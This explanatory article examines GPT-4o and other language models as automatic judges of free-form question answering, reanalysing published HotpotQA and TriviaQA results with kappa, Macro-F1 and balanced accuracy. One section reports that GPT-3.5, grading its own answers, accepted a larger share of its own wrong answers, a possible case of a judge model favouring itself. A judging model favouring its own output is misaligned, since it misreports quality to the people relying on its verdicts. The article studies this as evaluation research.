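# GPT-4o as a judge of open-domain question answering

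## What does it mean to have GPT-4o grade free-form answers?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions in free text without being given a passage that contains the answer. Researchers use it to test how much a language model knows and how often it makes things up. A grader, either a person or a program, has to decide which answers are correct before researchers can report a score.

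People are slow at grading free-form answers. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) needed more than 50,000 human judgments to compare models on a single set of questions. Many researchers therefore use a second language model to grade the answers. The model that answers the questions is called the candidate, and the model that grades the answers is called the judge.

GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. In its launch announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI explained that the "o" stands for "omni" because the model takes in text, audio, images and video. Only the text matters for grading. OpenAI also said there that the model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, in English at half the price for developers, which matters when there are thousands of answers to grade. Willison (2024) noted on launch day that developers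 could request it as either "gpt-4o" or "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". The dated name refers to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model.

Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, measured how closely judges of this kind agree with people. GPT-4o scored 0.946 on one question set and 0.784 on another. They were mainly interested in a panel of judges, in which two open-source models grade every answer and a third votes only when the first two disagree. Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad (2025) published the same scheme under a new name, *CLEV*, in December 2025.

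### Why comparing text undercounts correct answers

Each question in a dataset comes with a reference answer, or a list of accepted ones. The traditional grading method, exact match, counts an answer as correct only if its text equals a reference. It takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it ignores meaning. If the reference is "nuclear weapon", exact match marks "atomic bomb" wrong. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lionel Messi, whom people also call Messi, Leo Messi or Lionel Andrés Messi.

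Chat models make the problem worse because they answer in whole sentences, and a sentence never equals a two-word reference. Researchers have therefore loosened exact match so that an answer passes if a reference appears anywhere inside it. Badshah and Sajjad used this looser version, and it still accepted far fewer correct answers than human graders did. On one set of questions, it marked 31.7% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as correct, while human graders marked 66.3% as correct.

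The errors run almost entirely in one direction. Across 7,500 answers, Badshah and Sajjad found only 11 that exact match accepted and people rejected. In one of these, the reference gave 1944 as the end of a war and the candidate gave 1944 as its start. Wrongly rejected answers were far more common, and many were trivial rewordings, such as "School of Medicine at Harvard" for "Harvard Medical School". (Their list of correct answers that exact match missed also includes "British writer" for "William Shakespeare". That is a stretch, since their own instructions told human graders to fail answers that leave out essential information.)

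Text matching can change the ranking of candidates because it undercounts some systems' correct answers more than others'. Wang and colleagues graded five systems by hand on questions from Google users. A system that looks up passages before answering rose from 56.1% under exact match to 68.4% under human grading. It overtook ChatGPT-3.5, which rose from 57.9% under the looser matching rule to 64.3%.

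Many datasets also report F1, a word-overlap score that helps somewhat by giving partial credit. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference is "EPA" and the candidate answer is "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". One of the candidate's four words matches, and that word covers the whole reference, so the score is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4, even though the answer is correct.

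Ho and colleagues compared several grading methods with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human verdicts, word overlap 0.40, and the best language-model judge 0.85. Their candidates had a passage to read from, and the judges were open models rather than GPT-4o, but matching text has the same difficulty in both settings.

### The question sets

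Badshah and Sajjad drew 300 questions from each of five public datasets. The datasets differ in the kinds of questions they contain. They also differ in how many answers count as correct, which directly affects a judge.

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) is a set of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Most are multi-hop, meaning the answer depends on facts from more than one document. For example, one question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The reader must first identify the member as Andrew Wood and then find his former band, Malfunkshun. Each question usually has a single reference answer.

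TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For these answers, the dataset also accepts the aliases that Wikipedia lists, so a judge may receive a long list of alternative names where HotpotQA would supply one.

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia. These queries are often vague. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators' answers in the open-domain version matched as text only 49.2% of the time.

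AmbigQA studies that vagueness. Min and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of the Google questions, and more than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 if the asker means the London premiere, and on 16 November if they mean the general release in cinemas.

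FreshQA, a dataset from Vu and colleagues, has 600 questions in four groups. In the first three, the answers never change, change over years, or change within a year or less. The fourth has questions with false premises, such as "Which round did Novak Djokovic lose in at the 2022 Australian Open?" Djokovic did not play in that tournament. The reference answers need regular updates because a judge with an outdated reference will mark a correct, current answer wrong.

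### One grading call

A grading call is a single request to the judge. Badshah and Sajjad print one in full, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A call to GPT-4o has the same parts.

The request begins with instructions for the model to act as an impartial judge, decide whether a proposed answer is correct by comparing it to the reference answer, reply True or False, and briefly explain the decision. The material to be graded follows. The question, from HotpotQA, is which comic book was also written by the writer of "Crossed". The candidate, an older OpenAI model called GPT-3.5-turbo, answered "The Boys", reasoning that Garth Ennis wrote both. The reference answer is the Vertigo series "Preacher".

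The judge returned False. Its explanation was that Ennis did write "Crossed", but the candidate had not considered his other works, including "Preacher".

But Ennis did write "The Boys". The question as worded has several right answers, and the dataset lists only one. The judge followed its instruction to compare the answer with the reference, and the only reason in its explanation for marking "The Boys" wrong is the mismatch. A verdict like this measures whether an answer agrees with the reference, which is usually the same as whether it is correct, but not in this case.

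Human graders might well have reached the same verdict. Badshah and Sajjad told theirs to look things up where necessary but to base their decisions primarily on the reference answer. If the graders marked "The Boys" wrong on that basis, the judge's verdict counts as correct, and even perfect agreement between the judge and the graders would not reveal the problem.

This is reference-based judging. In reference-free judging, the request doesn't include a reference answer, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Such a judge could accept "The Boys", and it could also accept a fluent but false answer, since nothing in the request would contradict it.

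The request varies between studies. Wang and colleagues gave their judge the whole list of accepted answers, separated by slashes, and asked for only a Yes or No. Studies also differ on what "correct" covers. Vu and colleagues graded every answer under both a relaxed rule, which covers only the main answer, and a strict rule, which fails a response for any false claim, however minor. A response can pass the relaxed rule and fail the strict one, so a judge and a human grader who apply different rules can disagree even if neither has made a factual mistake.

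Grading one answer as right or wrong also differs from choosing the better of two answers, which is what many studies of language-model judges examine. A judge can prefer the less bad of two wrong answers or the more polished of two right ones, so its preference doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Comparison also introduces its own bias, since judges may favour an answer because of its position. High agreement with people on preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade answers as right or wrong.

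### Measuring the judge against people

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with a standard. Badshah and Sajjad used the majority vote of three graduate students in natural language processing, who marked each answer 1 or 0. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on the judge's verdict and the human majority's. The numbers below are an invented example with 100 answers.

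| | Human majority: correct | Human majority: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | A = 45 (right acceptance) | B = 10 (false acceptance) |
| **Judge: incorrect** | C = 5 (false rejection) | D = 40 (right rejection) |

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it marks wrong. The base rate is the share of the candidate's answers that are correct. If the human majority decides which answers are correct, the base rate is (A + C) / 100, or 50% in this example.

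Accuracy is the share of verdicts on which judge and humans agree:

Accuracy = (A + D) / (A + B + C + D) = 85 / 100 = 0.85

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. A judge that flipped a coin would match the human majority on about half of these answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

Kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of answers the judge accepts times the share the humans accept, plus the same product for rejections. Here it is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

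Macro-F1 treats the two verdicts as two classes and scores the judge on each. The F1 score of a class combines precision (when the judge gives this verdict, how often do the humans agree?) with recall (of the answers to which the humans give this verdict, how many does the judge catch?). This F1 counts verdicts. It is not the word-overlap score of the same name, which compares the text of two answers. In terms of the table:

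F1 for "correct" = 2A / (2A + B + C) = 90 / 105 = 0.857

F1 for "incorrect" = 2D / (2D + B + C) = 80 / 95 = 0.842

Macro-F1 = (0.857 + 0.842) / 2 = 0.850

Macro-F1 is a plain average, so it gives both classes the same weight, however few answers one contains. Badshah and Sajjad reported it alongside kappa for that reason. In the example, it nearly equals accuracy because half the answers are correct, but the two can differ widely when one class is much larger than the other.

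Accuracy and Macro-F1 don't show the direction of the errors. Swapping the counts of false acceptances (10) and false rejections (5), with A and D unchanged, changes neither figure, but it does change the candidate's reported score. In the table, the judge accepts 55 answers and the humans accept 50, so the candidate's score is five points too high. After the swap, the judge accepts 50 and the humans accept 55, so the score is five points too low.

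## How well did GPT-4o grade answers to HotpotQA and TriviaQA?

GPT-4o's Macro-F1 was 0.946 on HotpotQA and 0.784 on TriviaQA, measured against the human majority verdict. Both scores come from a short experiment in an appendix to the March 2025 paper by Badshah and Sajjad. They used five other judges in their main study and wanted to try a single, more powerful one here. GPT-4o graded answers from only one candidate, GPT-3.5-turbo.

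The figures here come from the March version. The abstract of the version Badshah and colleagues published in December 2025 contains no scores and doesn't mention GPT-4o.

### How the experiment worked

For the main study, Badshah and Sajjad drew 300 questions at random from each dataset's validation split, which developers keep out of training. The version of HotpotQA they used also supplies paragraphs to read, but the printed prompt for GPT-3.5, the candidate model, contains only the question. The TriviaQA version had no passages. GPT-3.5 therefore had to answer both sets from memory.

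The judges received a zero-shot prompt (one without worked examples) in the same format as the "The Boys" call. If a question had several accepted answers, as TriviaQA questions often do, the prompt included them all in a comma-separated list. Badshah and Sajjad set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 for every model. Earlier research had found that judges do worse as the temperature rises.

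They don't restate most of these details for GPT-4o. The temperature applied to "all models under study", and nothing suggests that the prompt was different. The number of answers is less certain, because one of their other side experiments used only 100. If GPT-4o graded the full sample, it gave 600 verdicts, 300 per dataset. It's also unclear which snapshot of GPT-4o they used. For the model, they cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4o.

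A bigger gap is that Badshah and Sajjad give no confusion matrix (a count of right and wrong acceptances and rejections) for GPT-4o, though they do for judges in the main study. They also don't report GPT-4o's kappa or the share of answers it accepted. Without any of these, readers can't tell whether GPT-4o was too lenient or too strict with GPT-3.5's answers.

### How reliable the human verdicts were

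The three graduate students who supplied the human verdicts were volunteers from the researchers' academic network. They saw the question, the reference answers and the candidate's answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They were told to accept an answer if it meant the same as at least one reference, and to allow extra information as long as it introduced no errors.

The three students almost always agreed with each other. On GPT-3.5's answers, their percent agreement was 98.7% for HotpotQA and 99.0% for TriviaQA. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.982 and 0.948. Together, these figures imply that the students split on only four of the 300 HotpotQA answers and three of the 300 TriviaQA answers, too few to explain a gap of 0.16 in GPT-4o's scores.

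The annotators probably agreed so often partly because all three were comparing short answers with the same references. They were also instructed to note difficult cases to discuss with each other, and Badshah and Sajjad don't say whether they measured agreement before or after any such discussion.

The students agreed less often on DeepSeek-V3's TriviaQA answers, with 90.0% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.456. Badshah and Sajjad attribute the low kappa to the large majority of correct answers, which makes agreement by chance very likely. But the students still split on about 30 answers, ten times as many as for GPT-3.5, so their verdicts would have been a less reliable standard for testing how well GPT-4o grades DeepSeek-V3's TriviaQA answers.

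### Five other judges on the same answers

The main study also reports scores for five other judges on GPT-3.5's answers to questions from the same two datasets. Two of these judges, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, are open models from Mistral AI. The table lists all six judges by HotpotQA score.

| Judge | Macro-F1, HotpotQA | Macro-F1, TriviaQA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.987 | 0.700 | 0.287 |
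| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.977 | 0.824 | 0.153 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.966 | 0.730 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o | 0.946 | 0.784 | 0.162 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.936 | 0.789 | 0.147 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.903 | 0.796 | 0.107 |

Badshah and Sajjad tried six judges, and GPT-4o ranked fourth on both HotpotQA and TriviaQA. All six scored lower on TriviaQA, though GPT-4o's drop was slightly smaller than the other five judges' average of 0.186. Kappa for those five also fell, from 0.81–0.97 on HotpotQA to 0.40–0.65 on TriviaQA.

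The ranking of the six judges also changed a lot between the two datasets. GPT-3.5 went from first on HotpotQA to last on TriviaQA, and DeepSeek-V3 went from last to second. Only Llama was in the top two on both.

GPT-4o's exact rank doesn't mean much, though. On HotpotQA, the human majority accepted 54.0% of GPT-3.5's answers, so the two classes are close in size and Macro-F1 is nearly the same as accuracy. The scores can therefore be converted into numbers of wrong verdicts. Out of 300 verdicts, GPT-3.5 got 4 wrong, Llama 7, Mistral 10, Mixtral 19 and DeepSeek 29. GPT-4o got about 16 wrong, if it graded the full sample. That is six more than Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, and three fewer than Mixtral. Differences of that size could easily come from which questions Badshah and Sajjad happened to draw. The 12-error difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is harder to attribute to chance.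 On TriviaQA, the scores of DeepSeek, Mixtral and GPT-4o are within 0.012 of each other, and changing a verdict or two could reorder them.

The other five judges were generally stricter than people. On TriviaQA, the human majority accepted 93.0% of the answers, while the judges accepted between 86.3% and 90.7%. On HotpotQA, the human majority accepted 54.0%, and the judges accepted between 50.3% and 54.0%. Mistral 7B matched the human figure on HotpotQA only because its five false acceptances offset its five false rejections. GPT-4o may also have been stricter than people, but its Macro-F1 alone isn't enough to tell.

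Badshah and Sajjad read 100 wrong verdicts from each judge in the main study. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral often rejected correct answers because the wording or level of detail differed from the reference. Some judges also gave too much credit to long, fluent answers and too little to short, correct ones. In other cases they correctly accepted rewordings, such as "Salma Hayek Pinault" for "Salma Hayek". Badshah and Sajjad didn't do the same for GPT-4o, so it's unknown whether it made the same kinds of errors.

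### GPT-3.5 as a judge of its own answers

GPT-3.5, one of the five judges compared, was grading its own answers. Models are known to sometimes favour their own output, so GPT-3.5's scores are a doubtful standard for assessing GPT-4o.

GPT-3.5 showed no sign of favouring its own answers on HotpotQA. It accepted 158 of them, and people accepted 162. The two disagreed on only four answers, so all four must have been ones that people accepted and GPT-3.5 rejected.

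The results differ on TriviaQA, where people marked 21 of GPT-3.5's answers wrong and GPT-3.5 accepted 10 of them. DeepSeek, Mixtral and Mistral each accepted 5 of the same 21, and Llama accepted 3. GPT-3.5 also accepted a larger share of its own wrong answers than of the other models'. It accepted 5 of Llama's 16, 9 of Mixtral's 28 and 8 of Mistral's 49. The counts of accepted answers are calculated from the published acceptance rates and kappas.

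These numbers are small, and favouritism is only one possible explanation. A model may also make the same factual mistake when grading that it made when answering. In either case, GPT-3.5's last place on TriviaQA partly reflects which model's answers it was grading, so GPT-4o's lead over it there, 0.784 to 0.700, is weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge of trivia in general.

### How far the result supports the authors' conclusion

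Badshah and Sajjad conclude that "even the most advanced models show inconsistencies" when they grade free-form answers, and say this matters most in fields where small errors have serious consequences. They use the result to argue for their panel, which scored 0.887 on the same TriviaQA answers.

"Inconsistencies" here can only mean that GPT-4o's agreement with people differed between datasets. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4o would grade the same answer differently a second time, which many readers would take the word to mean.

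GPT-4o's drop on TriviaQA shows that it is unsafe to assume its Macro-F1 of about 0.95 on HotpotQA will hold on other datasets. The result is much weaker evidence for the wider claim about "the most advanced models", because that claim rests on one model, which was by then ten months old. Every weaker judge in the study showed the same drop, so the pattern could have more to do with TriviaQA than with advanced models.

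The experiment also says little about whether stronger models make better judges. Badshah and Sajjad write that larger, more powerful models generally do better, and credit DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 with scores of 0.97 to 0.98 on three datasets, including HotpotQA. Their own table has DeepSeek at 0.903 on GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers, the lowest of the five. They also note that the most advanced model isn't always the best judge, and GPT-4o's fourth place fits that remark better. (The appendix isn't free of slips, either. It puts the panel's HotpotQA score at 0.984, where the main results for the same candidate have 0.993.)

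The choice of datasets probably makes GPT-4o look more uneven than it would across all five. Averaged over the other five judges, the scores on GPT-3.5's answers were:

| Dataset | Average Macro-F1 of the five judges |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.954 |
| AmbigQA | 0.951 |
| Natural Questions | 0.916 |
| TriviaQA | 0.768 |
| FreshQA | 0.741 |

GPT-4o was tested on HotpotQA, which had the highest average score of the datasets, and TriviaQA, which had the second lowest. The experiment did not test it on AmbigQA, Natural Questions or FreshQA. If it behaves like the other judges, it would do about as well on AmbigQA as on HotpotQA, and somewhat less well on Natural Questions. FreshQA, which includes questions with changing answers and false premises, would probably be at least as hard for it as TriviaQA.

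Badshah's later thesis, *Uncertainty-Guarded Selective Prediction for Large Language Models*, treats the unreliability of judges as a general problem. Its abstract describes them as vulnerable to "systematic bias, hallucination, and miscalibration", the last meaning that a judge's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. The thesis still includes the panel, but it also covers judges that search the web for evidence and judges that decline to give a verdict when they are too uncertain. That work may well justify the broader worry, but the GPT-4o experiment adds little support for it, because it doesn't show which answers GPT-4o graded wrongly or how confident it was.

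Badshah and Sajjad offer two explanations for the low TriviaQA scores. The first is that judges grade less accurately when a question has many accepted answers. The second is that correct answers heavily outnumber wrong ones, which they give as a reason to distrust kappa on this dataset. They don't test how much the imbalance also affects Macro-F1.

Their results for other candidates offer a clue. With four candidates and five judges, the main study contains 20 pairings for which both a HotpotQA and a TriviaQA score exist, and the TriviaQA score is lower in all 20. The size of the gap depends heavily on the candidate. Averaged over the five judges, it is 0.22 for Llama's answers, 0.19 for GPT-3.5's, 0.16 for Mixtral's and 0.11 for Mistral's. (The last figure includes a Macro-F1 of 0.925 for DeepSeek as judge, which doesn't fit the kappa of 0.754 reported for the same verdicts. The correct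 value is about 0.876, which would make the gap 0.12.)

All four cases use the same judges, questions and lists of accepted answers, but different candidates. Llama got 94.7% of the trivia questions right, GPT-3.5 93.0%, Mixtral 90.7% and Mistral 83.7%. The gap is smaller for candidates that got more questions wrong, so GPT-4o might have looked considerably more even-handed if Badshah and Sajjad had given it Mistral's answers to grade.

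## Does the lower TriviaQA score mean that GPT-4o made more mistakes?

The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o made more mistakes, because Macro-F1 depends on how many of the graded answers are correct as well as on how well the judge grades them. The human majority accepted 54.0% of GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers and 93.0% of its TriviaQA answers. Because of this difference, a judge can make the same number of mistakes on both sets and still get a much lower Macro-F1 on TriviaQA.

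Badshah and Sajjad did not publish counts of GPT-4o's mistakes, so the counts below are calculated from its two Macro-F1 scores, assuming it graded 300 answers from each dataset.

### A judge that is equally accurate on both sets

With 300 answers per set, GPT-3.5 gave 138 wrong answers on HotpotQA and only 21 on TriviaQA. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 94.6% of the time, whether the answer in front of it is correct or wrong. It would do as follows (the counts are rounded, but the scores come from the unrounded values):

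| | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 153 | 264 |
| Correct answers rejected | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 131 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 1 |
| **Total mistakes** | **16** | **16** |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0.942 | 0.710 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.946** | **0.840** |
| **Kappa** | **0.89** | **0.68** |

The judge makes 16 mistakes on each set, but its Macro-F1 falls by 0.106, compared with 0.162 for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was equally accurate on each set, the base rate alone would explain roughly two thirds of the reported gap.

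The whole fall comes from the "incorrect" class. On HotpotQA, 94% of this judge's rejections are right, because it rejects 131 wrong answers and only 9 correct ones. On TriviaQA it rejects correct answers at the same rate, but there are 279 correct answers, so it wrongly rejects 15. It rejects only 20 wrong answers, so just 57% of its rejections are right. Macro-F1 gives the "incorrect" class half the weight, although it contains 7% of the answers.

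### Which mistakes would produce 0.784?

Trying every possible combination of false acceptances and false rejections by GPT-4o on TriviaQA shows that only five give a Macro-F1 that rounds to 0.784.

| False acceptances (of 21) | False rejections (of 279) | Total mistakes | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 84.3% |
| 1 | 24 | 25 | 85.3% |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 86.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 87.3% |
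| 10 | 5 | 15 | 94.7% |

The HotpotQA score of 0.946 corresponds to about 16 mistakes. So GPT-4o made either one fewer mistake on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA or seven to ten more, and the published TriviaQA score is consistent with both.

The other five judges were all stricter than people on these TriviaQA answers, and each made at least 14 false rejections. GPT-4o would look much like the others if it made 23 or 24 mistakes, but would be the only lenient judge of the six if it made 15. The higher count is therefore more likely, though this is a guess about one model from the behaviour of others. Even 23 mistakes against 16 would be weak evidence that TriviaQA was harder for GPT-4o, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time between two equally hard sets of 300 answers.

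The two possibilities would have moved GPT-3.5's TriviaQA score in opposite directions. With 3 false acceptances and 20 false rejections, GPT-4o would have given GPT-3.5 a score of 87.3%, almost six points too low. With 10 false acceptances and 5 false rejections, the score would have been 94.7%, nearly two points too high. Badshah and Sajjad did not publish the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted, which would have shown which combination occurred.

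### How much can 21 wrong answers show?

Half of the TriviaQA score depends on only 21 wrong answers, and a sample that small shows very little about how often GPT-4o catches wrong answers. If it caught 18 of the 21, a 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch in a much larger sample runs from about 65% to 95%. If it caught 11, the interval runs from about 32% to 72%.

A single verdict also affects Macro-F1 more on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA. With 3 false acceptances and 20 false rejections on TriviaQA, one more false acceptance would lower the score by 0.013, compared with about 0.003 on HotpotQA.

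A standard approximation puts the 95% margin of error at about ±0.03 for GPT-4o's HotpotQA score and between ±0.07 and ±0.10 for its TriviaQA score, depending on which of the five combinations is correct. The approximation is rough because there are so few wrong answers. The gap between 0.946 and 0.784 is too large to attribute to chance. But given the base rate, a judge whose accuracy hasn't changed would be expected to score about 0.840, and the difference between 0.840 and 0.784 is small enough to be due to chance.

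### Do the other judges fit this explanation?

If the base rate has such a strong effect, a judge's kappa on TriviaQA should rise as the candidates get weaker, even if the judge makes the same number of mistakes. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fit this prediction well. Its number of mistakes can be calculated from its kappa and the share of answers it accepted.

| Candidate | Base rate on TriviaQA | DeepSeek's kappa | DeepSeek's mistakes (of 300) |
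|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.7% | 0.460 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.0% | 0.594 | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7% | 0.661 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 0.754 | 23 |

DeepSeek made 23 mistakes on Mixtral's answers and 23 on Mistral's, yet its kappa was 0.09 higher on Mistral's. Kappa also tends to rise for the other four judges, but it falls at one step for each of them.

The same method recovers the mistakes that each of the five judges made on GPT-3.5's answers, which GPT-4o also graded. The table lists false acceptances first and false rejections second. The "predicted" column shows the Macro-F1 each judge would have had on TriviaQA if it had accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones at the same rates as on HotpotQA.

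| Judge | Mistakes, HotpotQA | Mistakes, TriviaQA | Macro-F1, HotpotQA | Predicted, TriviaQA | Actual, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 0.903 | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6 + 13 = 19 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 0.936 | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 14 = 17 | 0.977 | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 25 = 30 | 0.966 | 0.897 | 0.730 |
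| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 + 17 = 27 | 0.987 | 0.923 | 0.700 |

DeepSeek made ten fewer mistakes on TriviaQA than on HotpotQA, but its Macro-F1 still dropped by 0.107. Mixtral made one more mistake on TriviaQA, and its Macro-F1 dropped by 0.147. A drop like GPT-4o's therefore doesn't prove that a judge made more mistakes.

The base rate accounts for only about half of Llama's drop, though, and less than a third of the drops for Mistral and GPT-3.5, which made far more mistakes on TriviaQA. The estimate of two thirds for GPT-4o assumes that it was equally accurate on both sets. Of the five judges whose verdicts can be checked, only Mixtral came close to equal accuracy.

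### Signs that TriviaQA was also harder to grade

Llama and Mistral, the two main judges in Badshah and Sajjad's panel, disagreed on 15.7% of GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers and 5.7% of its HotpotQA answers. These rates don't involve F1 scores or a correction for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement between judges for a similar reason, to separate real inconsistency from the effects of imbalanced classes.

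The two judges also disagreed more often on TriviaQA for each of the other candidates. The difference was smallest for DeepSeek's answers (14.3% against 10.7%) and largest for Mistral's (20.3% against 6.0%).

When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. On GPT-3.5's answers, the two judges disagreed 47 times on TriviaQA and 17 times on HotpotQA. These counts equal the total number of mistakes the two judges made on each dataset, so they never both misjudged the same answer. At their HotpotQA error rates, they would have made about 18 mistakes in total on TriviaQA instead of 47.

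Across all five judges, most of the added difficulty on TriviaQA was in spotting wrong answers. The judges accepted 27% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA, compared with only 3% on HotpotQA. Without GPT-3.5, which was grading its own answers, the figures are 21% and 4%. The judges rejected correct answers about equally often on the two sets, 6.1% of the time on TriviaQA and 5.8% on HotpotQA, though the rate was higher on TriviaQA for three judges and lower for two.

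These TriviaQA verdicts all concern the same 21 wrong answers, so a few tricky ones could account for much of the difference. A candidate that gets 93% of its questions right may get most of the others only slightly wrong, such as by naming the right family but the wrong brother, and near misses are harder to catch than wild guesses. This is speculation, because Badshah and Sajjad don't list the 21 answers. They attribute the difference to the long lists of accepted answers, but those would more naturally explain false rejections than false acceptances.

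It's also unknown whether GPT-4o had the same trouble. In the five combinations that fit its score, it accepts anywhere from none to almost half of the wrong answers.

### The kappa paradox

Badshah and Sajjad distrust kappa on TriviaQA because kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem, known as the kappa paradox, in 1990.

The paradox comes from the correction for chance. If people accept 93% of the answers and a judge accepts 88%, they will agree on about 83% of them even if the judge picks its 88% at random. That leaves only 17 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. The imaginary judge from earlier falls 5.4 points short of perfect agreement, which is about a third of those 17 points, so its kappa is 0.68. On HotpotQA, chance agreement is about 50%, so the same 5.4 points are only about a ninth of the remaining 50, and kappa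 is 0.89.

In extreme cases, kappa is close to zero even though the raters mostly agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified 57 clinical trials as randomising either individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals. The raters' agreement was 0.842, but their kappa was 0.042. Kappa can even be negative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court rulings, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11.

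Still, a low kappa on TriviaQA is more than a statistical artifact. A program that marked all of GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers correct would make 21 mistakes, fewer than Mistral or GPT-3.5 made as judges and fewer than GPT-4o made in four of the five combinations. Its kappa would be 0, which seems fair for a grader that doesn't read the answers. When nearly all the answers are correct, high agreement is easy to get and is weak evidence that a judge grades well.

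Imbalance alone does not produce a low kappa. The human graders accepted almost the same share of Llama's TriviaQA answers (94.7%) as of DeepSeek's (94.3%), but their Fleiss' kappa was 0.935 for Llama and 0.456 for DeepSeek. They disagreed about ten times as often on DeepSeek's answers, and the imbalance magnified the effect of that disagreement on kappa.

### Why Macro-F1 doesn't solve the problem

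Badshah and Sajjad turned to Macro-F1 because it weights both classes equally, which is a common argument. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, quotes several papers that chose Macro-F1 because their classes were imbalanced. But Macro-F1 still depends on the base rate. Opitz proves that both Macro-F1 and kappa change when one class grows or shrinks, even if the judge's error rate within each class stays the same.

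Each class's F1 score depends partly on precision, which varies with the mix of correct and incorrect answers. For the "incorrect" class, precision is the share of rejected answers that were actually wrong. At the same error rate, the judge mistakenly rejects more answers when more of them are correct, which lowers precision. Averaging the two classes' F1 scores doesn't remove this effect.

Researchers disagree about whether F1 or kappa is more robust to imbalance. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested judges on chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis, used kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa is more robust. Badshah and Sajjad preferred F1 to kappa for the same reason.

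### Measures that don't depend on the base rate

The simplest alternative is to report two error rates, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each rate is calculated within one class, so the size of the other class doesn't affect it. Opitz recommends reporting results class by class when there are only a few classes, and here there are two.

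Balanced accuracy combines them into one number:

Balanced accuracy = (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

The imaginary judge scores 0.946 on both HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The program that accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose judges by this measure. In one of its examples, two judges check 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

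Collot and colleagues favor A because judges are usually used to compare candidates. If one candidate has 10 points more violations than another, the difference will average about 6 points in A's verdicts and about 5 in B's, so it is easier to see with A. They also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the candidates in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for Macro-F1. The advantage is modest, and the simulation isn't very realistic because it drew the judges' error rates at random from the full range, which made about half of the judges worse than guessing.

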